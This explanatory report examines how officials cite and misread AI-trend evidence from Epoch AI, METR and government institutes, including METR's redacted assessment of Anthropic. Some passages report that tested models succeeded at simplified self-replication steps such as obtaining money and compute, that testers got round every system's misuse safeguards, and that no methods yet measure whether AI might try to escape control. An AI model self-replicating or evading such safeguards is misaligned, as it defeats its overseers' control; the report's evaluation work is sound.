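Errors in compliance advice matter because companies use it to work out which rules apply to them. Tech Jack Solutions' brief *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) cited Epoch as saying that frontier training compute had grown about 44-fold a year since 2023. Epoch's published rate is 4.4-fold a year for notable models and fivefold for frontier language models. Longterm Wiki's *Compute & Hardware*, which collects such figures, gives four- to fivefold. The 44-fold figure is most likely missing a decimal point, but it could also be a total mistaken for a yearly rate, since growth of 4.4-fold a year produces a 44-fold increase in about two and a half years.

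A quick calculation would have exposed the mistake. If training compute had grown 44-fold a year for three years from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have reached 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP, more than 3,000 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. At the price Heim and Koessler used, renting the chips for that run would cost over a trillion dollars.

The brief also reported that the number of models above the EU's threshold had jumped from 12 to more than 30 in 12 days. Epoch had already identified 33 such models by mid-2025, so that jump can't have happened in spring 2026. The brief's writer suspected that a change in counting might explain part of it, labeled the evidence weak and admitted having no working link to the source, but still told compliance teams that the scope of the rules had expanded. A developer's duties depend on the compute used for its own model, regardless of how many other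 companies cross the threshold.

Within days, a second brief, Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), called the 44-fold rate "confirmed" on the basis of earlier entries on the same site. But it left out the 12-day surge because its writer couldn't establish how quickly the count had risen.

News aggregators can misdescribe charts as well as numbers. AInauten News' *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* summarizes a magazine article about misreadings of METR's chart, but describes the chart as a bar chart of hacking and self-replication tasks, when it actually plots task length against each model's release date. AI chatbots can introduce similar errors into official work. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission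 had used generative AI in public documents. Its evidence was that ChatGPT had generated at least one link in an official reply. That shows some use of chatbots at the Commission, but not that a wrong figure reached a policy document.

### Ursula von der Leyen's prediction

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). On May 20, she replaced "some" with "we", saying that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought" models would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that now "we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

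The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) made a freedom of information request for the evidence behind Ursula von der Leyen's comments on AI. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the European Commission eventually cited statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. It cited no forecasting group. All three men run companies that benefit when governments expect rapid progress and invest in AI.

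In November, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). They dismissed the executives' claims as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" in the opening of their open letter, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces. More than 200 people had signed within a week. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission wasn't predicting human-level AI the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

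That reply is hard to reconcile with "we expect", but its weaker claim was correct. AI's progress in mathematics since then makes even the date look more plausible than it did to the people who signed the letter, though models are still worse than people at some work that requires judgment. Whether this counts as approaching human reasoning depends on what the phrase means, and von der Leyen never defined it.

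She wrongly presented three executives' opinion as the Commission's own expectation. Her listeners couldn't tell whose opinion it was, so they couldn't allow for the executives' financial interests. A forecasting group might not have given her a much later date, since *AI 2027*, published the month before, had AI surpassing the best human programmers in early 2027. But the group that published it defines the events it forecasts, so with its forecast the Commission could at least have said what event it expected.

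### Did the errors change any decisions?

There is no good evidence that any of these errors changed a government decision. Von der Leyen used AI as one example in arguing for a more flexible EU budget. She also mentioned the pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and natural disasters, and complained that the EU had allocated 90% of the current budget in advance. The precise date mattered little to her argument, because she was saying that nobody could know where innovation would lead. In her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*, she described the Commission's €2 trillion proposal for 2028–2034 as "more flexible", but her other reasons would have supported that flexibility without AI.

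Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue that speculation of this kind has already affected policy. They point to the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, in which new models are "expected" to bring a leap toward artificial general intelligence. The plan came out the month before the budget speech, so the speech can't have influenced it, though both may reflect the same company claims. They also cite the Commission's own generative AI project, which it expects to cost about €7 million over three years. The project is weaker evidence, because an office can find a chatbot useful whether or not AI is about to match human reasoning.

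Zaharieva's figure may have supported spending that the Commission already wanted. The Commission set aside nearly €100 million for AI in science in 2026–27 and launched a strategy on the subject soon after her speech. Only the drafts could show whether the discredited study affected the funding or the strategy.

The Star's article makes the boldest claim about the effect of a misreading. It says that chief executives made "radical shifts in strategy" because AI might eventually replace whole departments, and it treats this as one of several overreadings of METR's chart. METR doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace, but the executives had many other reasons to believe in automation, including their own use of the models.

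Errors that understate progress may do more harm because people are less likely to notice them. Scientists organized a protest over von der Leyen's statement, but nobody seems to have protested when officials went on using METR's seven-month doubling time. Over a two-year planning period, task length would grow 11-fold at that rate and about 100-fold with the newer doubling time of 3.6 months.

Reports of qualitative results can also omit the trend. Faisal's article says that no model "cleared the bar" on judgment-heavy work. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. An official who read only Faisal's article would not learn that models had improved rapidly over the year.

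### What can publishers do?

Officials still misread METR's time horizon even though METR defines it at the top of its results page and answers common questions there, so publishing the caveats isn't enough. Fithian recommends interpreting horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as the tasks get longer. A speechwriter with an hour to find a figure won't do this, though a ministry's statisticians could.

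It is better to put the essential qualification where people will copy it. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of METR's November update that capabilities are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure", so anyone who cites the full title repeats the warning. But the titles of Epoch AI's two findings on world computing capacity differ mainly by the word "new" and by two months. The findings would be much harder to confuse if their titles named the quantities, as in "all AI chips in use" and "chips sold each quarter".

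Publishers could also supply a sentence for officials to quote. For METR, it might read, "As of November 2026, the length of software task that AI agents complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months." This takes a few seconds to say and includes the date, success rate and type of task. A confidence interval would fit in a second sentence. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* includes Epoch's intervals even though it is a short news item.

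Giving each growth rate as both an annual multiple and a doubling time would help expose errors like the one in the compliance briefs. A reader who saw "44-fold a year, or a doubling every 5.6 months" could tell that one number was wrong, because 44-fold annual growth means a doubling every 2.2 months. A permanent web address for each version of a figure would let readers check a quoted number against the original, which the first brief's readers couldn't do.

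Publishers can do little about officials who never consult them. The Commission could have avoided most of the trouble over von der Leyen's speech by keeping the word "some", as used in Paris, and saying who it referred to.

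## How do officials judge whether the sources are credible?

Governments have rules for judging evidence, though nobody wrote them with AI forecasts in mind. Most cover analysis that officials produce or publish themselves. The rules apply to a figure from Epoch AI or METR only when a department uses it, and the department then decides how closely to check it.

### The formal tests

Britain's main guide to judging analysis is the Aqua Book, which the Treasury published in 2015. Three years earlier, errors in officials' calculations had forced the transport department to cancel a rail franchise competition, at a cost of at least £50 million. Under the guide, an analysis should be repeatable, independent, grounded in reality, objective and robust, and the analysts should deal properly with uncertainty. Someone who didn't do the work should check it, more thoroughly when more is at stake. Matt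 Clifford's assumption that compute requirements grow fourfold a year would do badly on repeatability because he gave no source for it.

The American rules are more legalistic. Under the Information Quality Act of 2000, agencies must ensure the quality of the information they publish, and people affected by it can ask for corrections. Under guidelines from the White House budget office, qualified outsiders should be able to reproduce the results if the information is "influential". A 2004 bulletin from the same office adds peer review, with stricter requirements for assessments that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year. In May 2025, President Trump signed an order on "gold standard science", which calls for research that is reproducible, open about error and free of conflicts of interest, among other things. Agency staff must also document uncertainty when they use science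 in decisions. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order, partly because it lets political appointees decide which research meets the standard.

None of this has had much visible effect on how the White House quotes AI trends. Eight months after the order, the Council of Economic Advisers wrote that many measures were "doubling every few months", in a sentence that gave no range or source.

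The European Commission often relies on disclaimers, like the one on Erben and colleagues' study of compute thresholds. A disclaimer protects the Commission politically but doesn't help readers judge whether the numbers are sound, because the Commission would attach the same disclaimer to a bad study. The International AI Safety Report at least marks sources written by companies with an asterisk.

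### Applying the tests to Epoch and METR

The table shows how the main tests apply to Epoch's database of AI models and to METR's 2025 trial, which timed experienced programmers working with and without AI.

| Test | Epoch's model database | METR's programmer trial |
|---|---|---|
| Open data | Free to download | Published |
| Published method | Estimation rules and formulas | Paper and code |
| Stated error | Within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 | 19% slower with AI (2–39%) |
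| Outside review | A conference paper on an early version | Comments from two prominent software engineers |
| Repeatable by others | The arithmetic, but not the undisclosed inputs | The statistics, but hardly the trial itself |

Anyone can redo Epoch's estimate for Llama 3.1 by multiplying three numbers. Outsiders can also repeat its estimate for GPT-4, but they have to use the same secondhand reports Epoch did, so they would catch mistakes in the arithmetic but not errors in the reports.

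METR reports that an economist replicated the trial's statistics. This check is useful because the result was surprising, and the developers had thought AI was making them faster. But the economist reanalyzed METR's data rather than running the trial again with other people. When METR ran a later version itself, 30–50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks, so METR (2026) thinks its newer estimate of AI's benefit is probably too low.

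Neither source fits the American peer-review rules neatly. Epoch keeps adding to its database, so a review of last year's version wouldn't cover the current one. An agency that used the data in an influential document would probably have to arrange its own review. Still, both sources are much easier to assess than the statements by three chief executives that the Commission cited to defend Ursula von der Leyen's prediction.

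### Does it matter who pays?

Epoch AI publishes a list of its larger donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given it about $47.8 million since 2022, nearly half of that in one grant in October 2026. The $47.8 million is about 96% of the total for donations whose amounts are listed.

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023, Politico reported that the organization, then called Open Philanthropy, was also funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics quoted in the press feared that the fellows would lead Congress to focus on remote catastrophes and to favor rules that suited the leading AI companies. Horizon has said it takes no policy positions and its funders don't choose the fellows.

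A senator could therefore get Epoch's data from a think tank's report, on the advice of an aide, when the same donor funds Epoch, the think tank and the aide. The senator could still ask someone else to recalculate Epoch's figures. The donor probably has more influence over what Epoch measures than over the results. For example, Coefficient Giving paid $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centers, while a donor with other concerns might have paid for a count of jobs lost to AI.

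Epoch's ties to companies have caused it more trouble. OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch kept some back as a check, but Epoch's associate director conceded that it should have been more open. The episode shows that an official could have taken a benchmark for independent when a company whose models it tested had paid for it, though it doesn't bear directly on Epoch's compute estimates.

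Epoch now promises to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. Its listed clients and partners include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, two investment firms and METR. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, and argues that any gains would give it more money in the situations where its work matters most. An official could object that Epoch would profit if investors believed its more optimistic projections. Epoch discloses the holdings, which are part of a diversified portfolio, but doesn't give their size on its funding page.

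Epoch stays out of lobbying and doesn't make policy recommendations. It also says that it considers editorial independence before taking on a client and that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI is good for the world. These are sensible safeguards, though outsiders can verify that Epoch doesn't lobby more easily than they can verify that it is independent.

### What officials have said

Officials rarely explain in public why they trust one of these groups, and they don't have to, so the best evidence is whom they choose to work with. An office that asks a group for help presumably thinks well of it. METR says it is a partner of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, and belongs to a consortium set up by the US standards agency, NIST.

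Officials who distrust the AI safety community have been more outspoken. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said the future of AI wouldn't be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That October, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". These attacks concern motives, and someone who thinks safety researchers exaggerate the danger can still accept that training compute grows about fivefold a year.

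The same administration has since accepted a role for outside evaluators, at least in principle. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed a White House accord on superintelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's own requirements for them include expertise and owning no shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic chooses which evaluators to admit and what they may publish.

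### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyze data.

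METR had unusually good but limited access to Anthropic. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company turned down some requests for data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models. One of its most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees. These dates let METR include models that Anthropic never released, which an outsider who watches only product launches would miss.

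Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was probably about double its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. There are several other estimates of the speed-up, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Estimate | Speed-up | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 | Effect of AI on its research |
| An indicator in the private version, as METR calculated it | 1.97 | Effect of AI on its research |
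| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores |
| The same, with other analytical choices | 1.1–2.9 | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores |
| The same, with all developers' models | 1.4 | Growth in benchmark scores |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 | Progress on well-specified tasks |
| Anthropic staff, in informal polls | About 12 | Speed at their own work |

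The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only errors in the models' scores. It leaves out uncertainty about the choice of models and the assumed difficulty of the test tasks. Brinsa reports that METR tried other assumptions about difficulty and found that most of them fit the data about equally well. Overall, METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a value of 1.3 or 3.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Applying that guess to the 1.4 figure implies that AI alone sped up progress about 1.3-fold, rather than the 1.7-fold that the AI Futures Project used.

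That guess is the weakest part of the assessment. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but that leaves hiring, better ideas and luck as possible causes. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. The staff's 12-fold estimate doesn't help much, because they gave it by reacting with emoji in Slack, and because a researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times as fast may still have to wait for it to run.

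METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could share its main conclusions but not most of its best evidence. Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying it was confidential and could help competitors move faster. The redactions cover intermediate measures from training, estimates of algorithmic progress, analyses of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. METR said readers would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

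METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic canceled this part of the review midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Kokotajlo had asked Congress in September to make companies disclose almost exactly this information.

METR's access still let it find a discrepancy that no outsider could have found. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, it put the central estimate just below two but said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". After comparing the versions and other data, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). In a companion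 to the assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

This is good evidence that METR is willing to contradict the company that gives it access, and so is its review of Anthropic's previous risk report. In that review, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion from the report's evidence alone, but it agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests.

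But METR needs access for its next assessment, and Anthropic can refuse it. METR acknowledges that companies could deny it access in future if it criticizes redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR was right to disclose this, though the disclosure also shows how few people are qualified to do the work.

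It is unclear whether the result served Anthropic's interests. The company was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, and investors might welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast. But the news also strengthens the case for regulating the company, and its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down.

### Parliament asks for the evidence

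The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had invited Anthropic to its session on October 13, took up the redactions on November 27. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic asking for the unredacted report, or some other access to the missing material, and for the basis of each redaction. He gave the company a week, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). The article also shows how uncertainty gets lost, because it presents METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as a further speed-up to come, while other accounts agree that it describes the current rate.

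British concern about access had been growing for some months. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined in September to submit its latest model to the AI Security Institute for testing.

Anthropic refused Byrne's request on December 4. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious. Byrne had asked for the basis of each redaction, but White gave one reason for all of them: the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, so Anthropic couldn't give it to the committee. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

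Her argument is much stronger against publishing the report than against showing it to a committee in private. Byrne (2026) made this point in a reply the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety". That criticism is a little unfair, because information that speeds up every developer could also make AI more dangerous. But Anthropic would have to explain why sharing the report with a committee that kept it secret would create that risk.

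As of December 5, 2026, the request was still open. Commons committees can formally order people in Britain to produce documents, but they have few practical ways to punish a refusal. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before another committee and suffered no penalty.

Byrne wanted to see the evidence because his committee has to "judge the risks faced by our country and constituents". He didn't question METR's competence or independence, but Anthropic's agreement with METR's findings wasn't enough for him. That agreement is some support for the findings, since Anthropic's staff have seen the redacted material. Brinsa quotes a similar comment from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". Outsiders can't check McCandlish's evidence either.

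### Rerunning a method or trusting a judgment

Skeptics can recalculate Epoch's compute estimate for Llama 3.1 without knowing who funds Epoch, but they can't recalculate METR's 80% figure. They can only ask whether METR's staff are competent, whether they depend on Anthropic, and how their earlier judgments have turned out. Questions about funding and job offers therefore matter a good deal for METR's assessment, though they matter little for a public database.

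The American guidelines of 2002 address part of this problem. When trade secrets prevent an agency from publishing its data, they call for "especially rigorous robustness checks" and a record of which checks the agency made. METR's alternative benchmark analyses are checks of this kind, and the public can see how much they changed the result. But the public can't see how much the answer would have changed if METR had given different weight to the redacted evidence about what caused the acceleration.

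Readers have filled this gap in different ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself in a continuing loop, less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also moved toward expecting automation sooner, but still thought a shortage of compute for experiments could well limit the speedup. He noted that METR wasn't confident about bottlenecks and that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of several of them. A ministry choosing between these readings would want to see the redacted analysis first.

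Six weeks before the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, warned against relying on this kind of evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgment. She thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could test. A financial auditor, by contrast, can keep a client's books confidential partly because the auditor and the reader agree on what the books should contain.

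Reading the unredacted report wouldn't let Byrne's committee rerun the assessment either. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and its own team didn't fully agree after eleven weeks. The committee could ask a specialist whether METR's conclusions were reasonable given the evidence METR saw, and whether the redactions hid any evidence against them. That second opinion would be useful, but if the committee kept its promise of confidentiality, the public would have to take it on trust as well.

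## Could governments produce this evidence themselves?

Britain already has a specialist body that Byrne's committee could consult. The AI Security Institute, part of the science department, has tested leading AI models since November 2023. The United States and the EU also have testing bodies, and Singapore gave the work to a research center at Nanyang Technological University. These bodies can already find out some things that outsiders can't. But they publish little, and the main official report on AI trends includes a warning not to read it as a forecast.

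| Body | Reported resources | Access to models | Published evidence on trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | Voluntary | A trends report in December 2025, then updates |
| US center at NIST | $10 million a year | Voluntary | It stopped publishing its research in 2026 |
| EU AI Office | 36 staff in its evaluation unit | It can request access by law | Joint Research Centre studies, partly using Epoch AI's data |
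| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | S$50 million to set up its host center | Voluntary | Joint tests with other countries' institutes |

The British figure is a rough inference from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that reports that the US center gets about an eighth as much funding as its British counterpart. Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant to Epoch AI was more than twice the US center's annual budget, although such grants often cover several years.

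The US center was called the AI Safety Institute under Biden, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, now runs both.

Congress may give the center more money. In June a House committee approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

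The EU AI Office is the only one of the four with legal power over the companies. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, carry out evaluations and request access to models, as Stan reports. Its evaluation unit is larger than Epoch was in 2025 (21 full-time staff), but unlike Epoch, the office has to enforce a law.

### What the British institute found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the main official alternative to the forecasting groups' data. The British government wanted it to "cut through hype and misinformation", according to its *Frontier AI trends report factsheet* (2025). The report covers more than 30 AI systems. The institute's staff gave models tasks that a computer could score, had agents attack a mock computer network, and tried to get past the safeguards companies use to prevent misuse. They also ran trials and surveys with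 people.

| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10%, early 2024 | 50%, 2025 |
| Length of cyber task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take people at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
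| Expert time needed to defeat one system's safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

The self-replication result comes from 11 of the institute's 20 tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. The models were best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and the institute thinks they are unlikely to succeed in the real world. The last row compares just two systems, both tested for biological misuse. Basic attacks still worked on some recent systems, and the institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

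Some of the headline numbers need explaining. The institute wrote that models were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. That figure is relative to the experts' score of 44%, so the best models scored about 83%. The word "apprentice" is also ambiguous, because the summary defines it as under a year of experience and the glossary as one to three years.

The executive summary contains a more serious mistake, of the kind that officials make with METR's figures. It states that "performance in some areas" is doubling every eight months, but the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is the measure that doubles. A success rate could not keep doubling, since it can double only once after reaching 50%. The summary gives the correct version a few lines later, so a careful reader could work out what the institute meant.

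For most tests, the institute's staff had each model try each task ten times. They calculated the error in the average score from the differences between tasks:

standard error = standard deviation of the tasks' success rates ÷ √(number of tasks)

Suppose a model attempts each of 100 tasks ten times and averages 50%. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, the standard error is five percentage points. If it succeeds in exactly five attempts at every task, the standard error is zero. To reduce the error in the first case, the institute would need more tasks, not more attempts. The standard error reflects how much the score might change with a different set of tasks, but not whether the tasks resemble real work.

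The results may also be too low. The institute often couldn't fine-tune the models, and it didn't give them as much computing power as they could use. In one experiment, its staff spent two weeks improving the software around a leading model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

### How does this compare with METR?

The institute used METR's method for measuring task length but applied it to its own cyber tasks, and it asked experts to estimate how long those tasks would take.

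| | AI Security Institute | METR's original version |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Cybersecurity | Software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Human times | Experts' estimates | Mostly timed attempts |
| Doubling time since 2023 | About 8 months, as an upper bound | 165 days (129–211) |
| Models named | No | Yes |

The institute estimates that task length doubles every eight months, a slower rate than METR originally estimated for the period since 2023. Over 30 months, task length would grow about 13-fold at the institute's rate and 46-fold at METR's. METR's better-known figure of seven months is closer to the institute's, but it is an average that starts in 2019.

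The results could still be compatible, because the institute called eight months an "estimated upper bound", meaning that the true doubling time may be shorter. One likely reason is that it tested later versions of some models from before 2025 but plotted them at their original release dates. If the later versions were better, the early points on the chart are too high, which makes progress since then look slower. The executive summary leaves out the words "upper bound", so an official who read only that page could mistake eight months for the best estimate.

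The figure also went out of date quickly, apparently as fast as data from outside government does. In a 2026 update, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that the length of cyber tasks was doubling "every few months", that the doubling had sped up, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

In several places the institute relied on outside groups for more than a method.

| Subject in the Trends Report | Outside source |
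|---|---|
| Whether task length is growing in other fields | METR |
| Gap between open and closed models, up to 8 months | METR |
| The same gap, 4 months | Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models |
| Training compute of closed models in a study of persuasion | Epoch AI |
| Progress of programming agents | SWE-bench, a public benchmark |

METR also relies on the institute, because it runs its tests on the institute's Inspect software. When their results agree, that is therefore only partly independent evidence, though the institute uses its own cyber tasks and produces its own scores on them. Different parts of the British government also use different outside figures. The Government Office for Science wrote scenarios with the institute's help and cited Epoch in them for a three-month gap between closed and open-weight models.

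The institute's most distinctive evidence comes from trials of how much AI helps people with a task, which neither METR's time horizons nor Epoch's compute estimates measure. In one trial, non-experts wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure, either with AI or with only the internet. The AI group had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. As a hypothetical example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have.

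### What can governments get that outsiders can't?

Governments' clearest advantage is that they can require developers to report data. The European Commission receives developers' own compute figures for models above the EU's threshold, so it can measure the growth of training compute without relying on test scores or secondhand accounts of hardware.

Access to unreleased models is a weaker advantage, because in Britain and the United States it depends on the companies' consent. In May 2026 the US center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier focus on rapid innovation. But in September Anthropic declined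 to submit its latest model to the British institute. METR was working inside Anthropic at about that time, so a nonprofit had access that a government didn't, though METR was studying the pace of research rather than testing the new model.

Governments also have secret intelligence. The US center conducts unclassified evaluations but works with the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department on methods and assessments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Intelligence could be very useful for questions such as how many AI chips reach China illegally. But it doesn't guarantee a better public estimate. The Commerce Department's figure for Huawei's chip output in 2025 was far below Epoch's later one, although they may have counted different chips.

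### What do outsiders do better?

Organizations outside government publish more than government institutes do. The UK AI Security Institute shared its results mainly with companies and other parts of government for its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. This was a bigger problem for legislators and the public than for ministers, who could see the results. Even the Trends Report doesn't name models or companies, so a hospital choosing an AI system can't learn from it whose safeguards an expert defeated in ten minutes.

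The institute says it wanted to show broad trends, not compare companies. It also had good reasons to keep the details of dangerous tasks secret. But an agency that needs a company's permission to test its models has another reason not to embarrass that company. METR has a similar reason not to embarrass Anthropic, yet it published its disagreement with Anthropic's risk report.

In the United States, publication now depends partly on politics. The center stopped releasing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Both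 could happen, but more money wouldn't help Congress much if only the White House saw the research.

The center is also a less neutral source for other countries because its official tasks include representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A European official might still trust its test results, but would have reason to be more careful with its judgment about whether a model needs regulating.

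Hiring is also harder for governments, because civil-service rules limit what most agencies can pay, while a nonprofit can set its own salaries. Obernolte's bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the US center could hire. He proposed removing that cap, but withdrew the amendment because he didn't know what the right number was.

### Making companies forecast

A regulator could also ask AI companies for their own forecasts. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires this of developers of systemic-risk models that sign its safety and security chapter. They must define risk tiers for their models, for example by how much a model could help an attacker. They must then estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has already reached.

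The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to explain its assumptions and uncertainty. Most witnesses give a legislature less detail than this. Developers also know their training plans and the scores of unreleased models, so their forecasts for the next year should be better than an outsider's. But signing is voluntary, and the forecasts go to the AI Office. A developer has to publish a summary of its safety framework only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

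The Code lets a developer take into account aggregate forecasts made with other companies. Pooling sounds attractive because one company's error may cancel out another's, but the method has to suit the question. Suppose five developers each see a 20% chance of reaching a dangerous tier by the end of 2027. The average is 20%, but the AI Office needs to know the chance that at least one of them gets there. If the five outcomes were independent, it would be

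1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

If the outcomes were so closely linked that either all five developers reached the tier or none did, it would be 20%. The true figure is probably in between, since developers use similar methods and chips but make their own breakthroughs. An official who saw only the average could greatly underestimate the risk.

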